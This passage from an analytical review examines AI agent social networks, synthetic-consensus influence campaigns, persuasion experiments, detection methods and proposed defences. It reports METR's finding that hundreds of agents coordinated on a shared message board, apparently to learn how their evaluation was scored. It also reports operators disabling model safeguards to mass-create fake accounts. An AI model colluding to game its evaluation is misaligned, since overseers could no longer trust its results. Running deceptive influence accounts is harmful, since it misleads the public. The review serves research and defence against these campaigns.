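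Negative posts also received an average of 1.54 comments, 3.6 times the average of 0.43 for neutral posts. This ratio probably overstates how much negativity attracts comments, because the neutral posts likely include the hundreds of thousands of token posts, which gave other agents little to discuss.

Sentiment showed little sign of building up over time. The tone of a day's posts correlated with the tone of that day's comments at 0.55 and with the tone of the next day's comments at 0.54. If negative posts had mainly affected comments after a delay, the next-day correlation should have been higher.

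### What the agents remember

These studies disagree less once we account for the different outcomes and periods they cover. Hostile or negative replies are reactions to text in the agent's prompt. Li, Li and Zhou looked at up to 20 later posts on whatever subject the agent chose, and *Attraction, Not Adaptation* covered several months. An agent can respond strongly to a post without showing any effect from it the next day.

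The samples also differ. Comparing an agent's 20 posts before a comment with its 20 posts after requires at least 40 posts, but the agents in *MoltNet* wrote 7 on average. The before-and-after test therefore covers only an unusually prolific minority, which might also be the most automated.

Whether influence can last depends on what an agent retains between visits, and the papers contradict one another on this. Li, Li and Zhou write that Moltbook's agents have memory and Chirper's have none. But Hashemi and Macy write that every Chirper agent has a memory of past posts and actions. Li, Han and colleagues write that Moltbook agents don't appear to have an explicit memory of their own history, and Zerhoudi and colleagues write that these agents have no persistent memory across sessions.

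In a passage quoted by Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook instructs each agent to record when it last checked the platform, so at least that timestamp survives between visits. The timestamp doesn't preserve what other agents wrote, but some agents may well remember more than others because they run on their owners' machines.

If most Moltbook agents forget what they read, the before-and-after test found no lasting influence because the agents couldn't retain it, not because they resisted it. Memory could also explain why linked agents grew more alike on Chirper while long-standing members of Moltbook communities didn't. But the platforms differ in their models, rules and years of operation too. A better test would give memory to a random half of the agents on one platform and see whether only that half changed.

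Some influence can last even when agents lack memory, because a thread stays on the platform after an agent leaves and the next agent can copy it, as the agents on the public wiki did.

### How much people steer

An agent's post may also come from its owner. When Moltbook's agents seemed to discover consciousness and start a religion called Crustafarianism, many observers thought the behaviour was spontaneous. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to identify human involvement from the timing of posts.

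The method relies on OpenClaw's schedule. An agent that acts by itself should post at fairly even intervals, whereas an owner who tells it to post can do so at any time. Ning Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = (standard deviation of the intervals between posts) / (average interval)

Intervals of 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours have an average of 4 hours and a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0.18. Intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but a CoV of 1.3. Ning Li treated a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence.

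Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts in the first two weeks, 15.3 percent counted as autonomous, 54.8 percent as human-influenced and the rest as unclear. The other 82 percent of all agents had posted too little to classify. None of six widely reported phenomena, including the claims of consciousness and the religion, began with an account that clearly posted at regular intervals. Ning Li attributes four of them to people.

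The main validation comes from a security failure that took Moltbook offline at the end of January, after which every agent needed its owner to renew its access. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, and Ning Li concludes that agents under human control returned first. This contradicts another passage in the paper, which explains a high share of regular agents after the restart by saying that they resumed before the other agents' owners returned.

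The outage may have made agents look irregular. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, 20 times, but also has one gap of 44 hours, the length Ning Li gives for the outage. Its CoV is about 1.4, so it counts as human-influenced. Agents that were active before the outage and returned quickly are most likely to have such a gap. Unless the calculation excludes the gap, the gap itself produces part of the validation result.

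According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook also changed its schedule on February 5, telling agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours. An agent that posted 12 times at four-hour intervals and then 40 times at half-hour intervals would have a CoV of 1.1 without any human involvement.

Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret irregular timing in the opposite way, as evidence of automated scripts. Among the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of their study, 99 were irregular, typically alternating rapid bursts of activity with pauses. The busiest performed 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a person. They counted comments as well as posts and chose only extremely active agents, so both interpretations may be right about some accounts. But we can't tell from irregular timing alone whether a person was involved,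 so 54.8 percent is not a reliable estimate of the share of agents that people steered.

Tracing a topic to a person wouldn't rule out influence among agents. If an owner wrote the first post about Crustafarianism and other agents took it up because they read it, those agents were influenced. Shared training is a strong alternative explanation for the discussion of consciousness, since language models readily discuss the subject. About 88 percent of the material on consciousness was new posts rather than replies, which doesn't suggest that the topic spread mainly through conversation.

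Ning Li has firmer evidence of coordination. Four accounts wrote 32.4 percent of the comments in the data, almost all of them on February 5. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, with an average similarity of 0.16 compared with 0.26, so a search for repeated wording would probably have missed them. The timing strongly suggests common control, but the data don't show that the comments changed what other agents did.

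Agents can also resemble each other because they share an owner, but it is unclear how many do. Security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed at the time. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 linked X accounts, nearly all of which controlled a single agent, but they could count only agents whose profiles showed such a link.

### The same checklist for every agent

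Agents on Moltbook download the same instructions from the site even when they have different owners. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute much of the agents' behaviour to these instructions. For example, the median first comment arrived 55 seconds after a post, but 97.3 percent of comments never received an upvote. They explain that the checklist in the instructions included commenting but not upvoting. General advice, such as to upvote good posts, had little effect until it became an explicit step.

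They used archived copies of the instructions to identify six changes and compared the platform before and after each.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Limit of 100 comments a day | No visible change |
| February 5 | Check-ins every 30 minutes | Posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| February 8 | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
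| February 14 | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| February 25 | Puzzle before a post becomes public, and looser rules on following | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
| About March 1 | New checklist | Posts fell by 48% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues call these natural experiments, but other events happened around the same time. The week before February 8 included a flood of comments, which reached 2.2 million in one day. New agents' activity might have fallen as the flood ended, even without the limits. The week before the cryptocurrency ban included the token craze of February 9. The number of cryptocurrency posts fell by 83 percent, but their share of posts in the main community fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 percent because other posts declined too.

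The February 8 limits applied only to new agents, so they allow a better comparison. If established agents kept commenting at the same rate while new ones stopped, the limits would be a convincing explanation.

Despite these doubts, a shared checklist is a serious alternative to influence as an explanation for agents' behavior on Moltbook. When thousands of agents start behaving differently on the same day, they may all have downloaded the same file. The instructions also suggest what to post. Before the outage, 17.2 percent of the material mentioned "my human". Ning Li found the idea in Moltbook's own suggestions, which invited agents to share something they had helped their human with that day, though an observer might take the phrase for slang that agents had picked up from one another.

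### A shared message board

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had used a shared message board and about 700 had joined one action. Neither number measures how many joined because of what they read there. METR judged that their main motive seemed to be learning how their evaluation was scored, and agents in the same situation could have arrived at that motive separately. The board could still have influenced them by showing that others were already taking part or by helping them act together. To measure the board's effect, researchers would need to know how many agents with the same task would have done the same thing without it.

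## Effects on people: experiments and uncovered campaigns

People often treat agreement among many others as evidence. Schroeder and colleagues think that swarms of agents could exploit this, and they put synthetic consensus first among the harms they describe. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. A swarm spreads one view across many communities, in different words and from accounts that seem unrelated.
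2. People take these accounts for separate individuals.
3. They conclude that the view is more common than it is.
4. They move their own opinions toward it.
5. Some of them repeat it, which adds real voices to the false ones.

Trusting a crowd can be reasonable if its members judge independently. Suppose five people each have a 60 percent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and all five agree. Someone who started at even odds should multiply them by 0.6/0.4 five times, which gives 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 88 percent. If one operator writes all five posts, they count as one opinion, and the probability is 60 percent at best. A reader who mistakes the five accounts for independent sources would still arrive at 88 percent.

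Researchers have tested parts of this argument. Schroeder and colleagues cite studies in which people rated falsehoods written by language models as more human-like than falsehoods written by people. This supports the idea that people will mistake the accounts for individual people, although a convincing post is easier to produce than an account that stays convincing for months. Asch's line-judgment experiments support the claim that people move toward a majority, at least when they are in the same room as the majority.

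It is less clear how much weight people give to a majority compared with evidence. In their 2025 preprint, Schroeder and colleagues wrote that citizens update their opinions on perceived peer norms, "not evidence". In *Science* they wrote only that norms count for more than evidence. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because evidence can change people's minds. Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026) discuss in *Scaling Laws* how one-to-one conversations with chatbots can lastingly reduce belief in conspiracy theories by presenting evidence, and can also change which candidate voters prefer.

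Schroeder and colleagues call their account of these harms conditional. They expect a stronger effect where platforms display signs of popularity and reward coordinated posting, and a weaker one elsewhere. They offer evidence for individual steps in the sequence but do not test the sequence as a whole.

### Several agents and one person

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested whether several agents that agree with each other influence people more than one agent does. They randomly assigned about 94 adults to an online discussion with one, three or five agents. Each participant discussed self-driving cars and violent video games, and the agents took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other.

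All three groups read the same scripted arguments. A single agent presented them all, while multiple agents took turns. GPT-4 added only short replies to what the participant wrote. The researchers could therefore vary the number of speakers without varying the total amount said. Participants rated their agreement with five statements per topic on a six-point scale, before and after the discussions.

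When the agents disagreed with participants, those who faced three agents moved 0.51 points toward the agents' position on average, while those who faced one moved 0.16 points away. The difference is 0.67 points, with a 95 percent interval of very roughly 0.2 to 1.1. Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and more participants in the five-agent group rejected the agents' arguments and moved further from their position.

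When the agents agreed with the participant, opinions became more extreme by 0.25 points with one agent, 0.13 with three and 0.58 with five. The effect did not increase steadily with the number of agents.

These results are fragile. Song and colleagues tested two outcomes in four overlapping situations. Three of the eight tests were significant, with p-values of about 0.007, 0.02 and 0.03, but none meets the threshold of 0.00625 that a strict correction for eight tests requires. That correction is conservative for overlapping tests, but a larger study could easily find something different. The five-agent group was also about seven years younger on average than the others. Song and colleagues found that younger people were more susceptible, which makes it even more surprising that five agents had no advantage over three.

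The participants also knew they were talking to AI. As Song and colleagues point out, anyone can set up many agents that draw on the same data, so the number of agents that agree is no evidence that they are right. Participants still reported more pressure to agree with a group than with a single agent, and some described wanting to belong. Psychologists call this normative influence, in contrast to informational influence, where people treat others' opinions as evidence.

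Synthetic consensus depends much more on informational influence. The experiment therefore supports the related claim that people can feel pressure from a group even when they know its members are machines. The effect might be larger if people believed the agents were human, but it might be smaller on a social network, where most accounts in a feed never address the reader directly.

A closer test would show everyone the same ten posts, from either one account or ten, and tell half the readers that one operator wrote them all. Readers would give their own opinion and estimate how many other people share the view in the posts. If people treat the accounts as independent evidence, ten accounts should affect their answers more than one account does, and that difference should be smaller among readers who know about the operator.

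### What agents did in real campaigns

The fox8 botnet, an early network of accounts run by a language model, dates from 2023. Menczer, who also co-wrote the Science article, writes in Salon that he and his colleagues found more than a thousand bots on Twitter promoting cryptocurrency scams. The bots held realistic discussions with one another and with people, and retweeted each other, which led Twitter's recommender to show their posts more widely.

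The researchers found the fox8 accounts because the operators had carelessly left ChatGPT's refusals, which described it as an AI language model, in some posts. Botometer, the team's own bot detector, couldn't distinguish the accounts from human ones, and tools trained to recognise AI-written text also failed. Menczer believes fox8 was only a small part of the similar activity there, since a better programmer would have filtered out the refusals.

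In September 2026, the New York Times reported on campaigns that it attributed to Iran, China and two Israeli companies. In the version printed by The Indian Express, US officials and security researchers said that hundreds of agents had opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with posts about politics and current events. In a longer version, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), officials added that the agents had coordinated their messaging, and that this was one of the first times agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. Anews' *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) instead reports that they handled nearly the entire process. The officials considered the campaigns crude.

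People still made important decisions before the first post. They chose freely available Chinese models, which no company can shut down once they run on private hardware. In most of the campaigns, they also switched off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from creating fake accounts.

The Iranian agents posed as ordinary Americans living in major cities. They tagged journalists and politicians in comments that contained popular memes and criticism of the Republican Party. Nearly 80,000 people followed the accounts, which were active in the first half of 2026.

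The Times traced one of the Israeli campaigns to IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company. A US security official said its agents had created thousands of accounts and used them to comment on Israel's coming elections. Maor Sellek, one of the founders, replied that "IntelEye does not operate influence campaigns" and described the project as an experiment on the safety of AI models. According to the Israeli news site ynet, he said the company had bought about 10,000 accounts, and agents running on the Chinese model DeepSeek had used about 1,000 of them. He said the agents chose the topics and wrote the posts without direct human involvement.

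Some of IntelEye's accounts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him. This is consistent with either an experiment or an attempt to stir up arguments. A measure like directional lift could miss the effects of such a campaign, because movement in opposite directions would cancel out.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said the activity appeared to be a coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts on several platforms, and that its automated systems had removed most of the accounts. Sellek conceded that IntelEye should have told the platforms about the experiment. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reports that the accounts had little success engaging users.

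Outsiders can't check much of this, because the officials spoke anonymously and Meta's August report gave no details of the Iranian and Israeli campaigns it mentioned.

### What AI companies can see

Companies that make language models can see a campaign earlier, while its operators are still preparing it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations that used its Claude models. The largest by geographical spread targeted audiences on six continents, and Anthropic traced it to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The operation consisted of about 70 fake news websites, a matching X account for each site, and more than 250 other X accounts that commented on and spread the articles.

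The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Claude mainly wrote original articles and rewrote real ones, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. This was closer to automated writing than to a swarm, because the agency had designed the process and fixed the format of every article.

Another operation offered its services to political clients in Malaysia. Anthropic linked it to an Istanbul technology company and found that the operation managed about a thousand fake X accounts. The operators used Claude to build the software for running these accounts and tracking their results.

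Some operations kept their instructions, approved sources and banned words in shared files. Anthropic observes that the people producing content therefore didn't need to coordinate with or even know one another. Moltbook's checklist aligned its agents in much the same way. An investigator who looked only for messages between participants would have found no sign of a common plan.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also describes operators who used ChatGPT as an assistant to write posts for invented personas, produce code to automate logins, and edit reports on their own work.

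### From followers to changed minds

Evidence from uncovered campaigns can establish who controlled the accounts, what they posted and sometimes how many people saw it, but these facts don't show that anyone changed their mind.

The figure of 80,000 followers doesn't measure how many of them saw a particular post, and it may count some people several times if it adds up the followers of many accounts. Some followers may also have been fake, as they were in the LKM network, where invented personas followed the X accounts. Selection is a problem here too, because people who choose to follow an account that criticises Republicans probably disliked Republicans already.

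The number isn't large by historical standards either. According to DFRLab's *Iranian election interference* (2024), a group of Iranian accounts that platforms removed in January 2019 had about two million followers, 25 times as many. People ran those accounts without today's language models. The comparison shows that automation hasn't yet restored the reach Iran once had, but not that agents are worse at attracting followers, because platforms have since become stricter with Iranian accounts.

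View counts can be even less informative. The Malaysian operation's software had a setting for how many artificial views each client should get, and Anthropic saw a request for a million views on the prime minister's account. The operators' dashboard showed millions of views for one official, but those figures came from the operators' own tools and Anthropic couldn't verify them.

Anthropic rates reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays in one community on one platform, to Category Six. It placed the LKM and Malaysian operations in Category Two, meaning their content appeared in several places but showed no sign of spreading among real users. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four because a local radio station broadcast its material every day. Across all nine cases, the widest real audiences came from state media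 such as radio and television, which already had listeners and viewers before models wrote any of the content.

Most of the material attracted little or no genuine engagement, partly because Anthropic shut down several operations before they could build an audience. Its cases may therefore underestimate what a campaign could achieve if nobody stopped it. The cases also include only operators who used Claude and got caught.

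Renée DiResta, who studies propaganda at Georgetown University, reached a similar assessment in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026). She wrote that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether these campaigns affect public opinion. The evidence is firmer for quantity than for quality. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) expected more sophisticated operations, based on earlier predictions, but found that AI had mainly made production faster and larger in scale.

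### Changing what people think others think

Researchers may have been measuring the wrong outcome. A campaign might change what people talk about or what they think others believe without changing their private opinions.

Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University make this case in an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. They studied Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spreads invented stories largely through social media influencers, so their study is about people rather than agents. They chose 11 stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife. Each story contained a word, such as "Cartier" or "yacht", that hardly anyone had used about him before.

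The researchers counted posts on X that mentioned Zelenskyy and calculated what share of them also contained the word. The share was close to zero before a story appeared and averaged about 8 percent in the week afterwards. Because the word was so rare in these posts beforehand, the increase is good evidence that the campaign caused the conversation. A secret hashtag is useful in a simulation for the same reason. But the count also includes posts that mock or debunk a story, and posts by the influencers who spread it.

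Linvill argues that changing the conversation can be as powerful as changing minds, because policymakers may mistake what people discuss for what they believe. That is plausible, but the 8 percent figure measures only the conversation. To show that perceptions changed, researchers would have to ask policymakers or ordinary users what they think others believe and compare their answers with an accurate poll, much as YS did with agents.

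DiResta's uncertainty is compatible with the Clemson result because they concern different outcomes. People can misjudge what others think without being persuaded of anything, which makes the threat more plausible, but an effect on perceived norms needs its own evidence. The null result for Russia's Internet Research Agency concerned opinions and turnout, so it neither supports nor rules out such an effect.

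### How investigators infer common control

Outsiders usually can't see who runs an account, so they look for behaviour that independent users would rarely produce. The LKM network left several such clues. Its operators registered the websites within ten weeks and hosted them on shared infrastructure. They created most of the commenting accounts in June and July 2025. On September 11, the websites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another, all about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda.

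How suspicious a three-minute gap is depends on what else could have caused it. Suppose that two independent websites each publish one article on the conflict at a random moment in the day. The chance that they do so within three minutes of each other is

1 − (1,437 / 1,440)² ≈ 0.4%

Now suppose that both are responding to a news agency report and publish at a random moment within half an hour of it. The chance becomes

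1 − (27 / 30)² = 19%

Timing alone can be weak evidence of coordination when there is breaking news. Nearly identical wording makes the evidence stronger, unless both websites copied a news agency's text. Shared hosting is better evidence, because neither the news nor a common source explains it.

Language models can vary their wording, so wording is weaker evidence that accounts are coordinated. Ning Li could still identify four Moltbook accounts by their timing, but a swarm could vary its timing too.

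Some human-run networks already seem to be moving in this direction. Two Six Technologies, a US company, trained models to identify covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X and found that these accounts were behaving more like people. VPN Central's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online* reports that their post volume fell by about half between 2024 and 2026, and that they posted more slowly and used more images and languages. These trends cover only the accounts that the company's models can recognise, so they may leave out the least obvious ones.

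A shared change of purpose may reveal that accounts are coordinated. Fox News reported that Clemson researchers had linked at least 62 accounts on X, Bluesky and Instagram to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The operators posed as people in the Americas, England, Scotland or Ireland. The accounts formed three separate campaigns, but all three switched together to defending Iran when war broke out with Israel and the United States, according to the study quoted in The Jerusalem Post.

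Accounts with very different supposed owners all began defending Iran at the same time. This is better evidence of coordination than their shared subject, which proves little because a war also changes what real people post about. The reports don't show that language-model agents ran these accounts, but the same sign can be used whether people or agents write the posts.

### Why real movements can look coordinated

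Genuine activists also post at the same time, use the same slogans and share one another's messages. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that sudden bursts of grassroots activity are hard to distinguish from a swarm, and that attackers could train agents to imitate these bursts.

Even an accurate detector can make many mistakes when most accounts are genuine. Suppose that 100,000 accounts are discussing a proposed law and that one operator runs 1,000 of them. A detector catches 90 percent of the operator's accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It flags 900 fake accounts and 990 genuine ones, so slightly more than half of the flagged accounts are genuine.

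Then a trade union asks its members to post about the law on the same evening, with the same slogan. This can make the detector less reliable when many citizens are trying to be heard. If the share of genuine accounts that it flags rises to 5 percent, it flags 4,950 of them, and about 85 percent of all flagged accounts now belong to real people.

Such errors could help campaign operators. Schroeder and colleagues warn that opponents can discredit real users by falsely accusing them of being bots. They add that some operators may welcome exposure, because people who learn that many accounts are fake begin to doubt the rest.

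People may use AI to write posts without deceiving anyone. Someone who isn't fluent in a language might have a model write their posts, and thousands of such users would share a writing style. Their opinions would still be their own, so evidence that a model wrote the text isn't evidence that one operator controls the accounts.

### Proposed defences

Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms continuously search for statistically unlikely coordination and submit their detectors to public audits. The detectors would use where accounts come from and how they act together, not whether their posts are true, so platforms wouldn't have to rule on every political claim. But genuine movements are coordinated too, and the detectors could flag them, so an audit would have to report how often real people are flagged during protests and elections.

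They also suggest optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let users hide them. The shields would score posts on the user's own device to protect privacy, and users could share anonymous feedback as an early warning. But swarms could submit false reports to clear their propaganda or get their opponents flagged.

Researchers could test the detectors on simulated swarms before real swarms appear, but the tests would be only as good as the simulated public. A detector tuned to a crowd as uniform as the one in *TeleTwin* might misjudge real people, who vary more, so its designers would need to check it against real conversations.

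Another proposal is to make it harder to run many accounts by verifying that each has a human owner, while still letting people post anonymously. Schroeder and colleagues don't consider this a complete solution, because millions of people lack identification and attackers can hijack verified accounts. IntelEye's purchase of about 10,000 accounts also suggests that existing accounts are easy to buy. The researchers therefore also propose disrupting the market for manipulation by denying revenue to content that swarms spread and publishing audited figures on bot traffic.

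They want an "AI Influence Observatory" to bring evidence together. In the preprint, this was a UN-backed body whose board included delegates from member states. It would have collected anonymised signals from platforms and AI companies and ranked each incident by strength of evidence and likely harm. In the Science version, it is a looser network of academic groups, civil-society organisations and international institutions. It would set common standards for evidence and publish verified reports, which regulators could use when deciding on penalties. A network is harder for any one government to control, but may have less power to make companies hand over data.

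AI companies hold some of the most useful data. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Iran's Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here's How to Push Back* recommends that these companies report more systematically on the operators they observe debugging code, preparing material and writing up their own successes. Such reports wouldn't cover campaigns that run freely available models on private hardware, including those in the Times report.

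A quarter of the foreign disinformation operations that the EU's diplomatic service detected in 2025 involved AI tools, according to Mako's *Why Europe's Safeguards Against AI Disinformation Won't Stop Russia's Next Move* (2026). Yet the EU's AI Act has no separate category for coordinated activity by agents, and Mako argues that current rules focus too much on individual pieces of content.

Independent researchers also need better access to platform data. Menczer writes that they have lost the data they would need to detect these campaigns, and Warren's team relied mainly on counts of posts. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to provide access that protects users' privacy. If that access included records of who had seen a campaign's posts, researchers could survey those people and similar people who hadn't, asking what they believe and what they think others believe. Selection would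 still be a problem, as it was among Yahoo's users, unless the posts had been shown to people at random.
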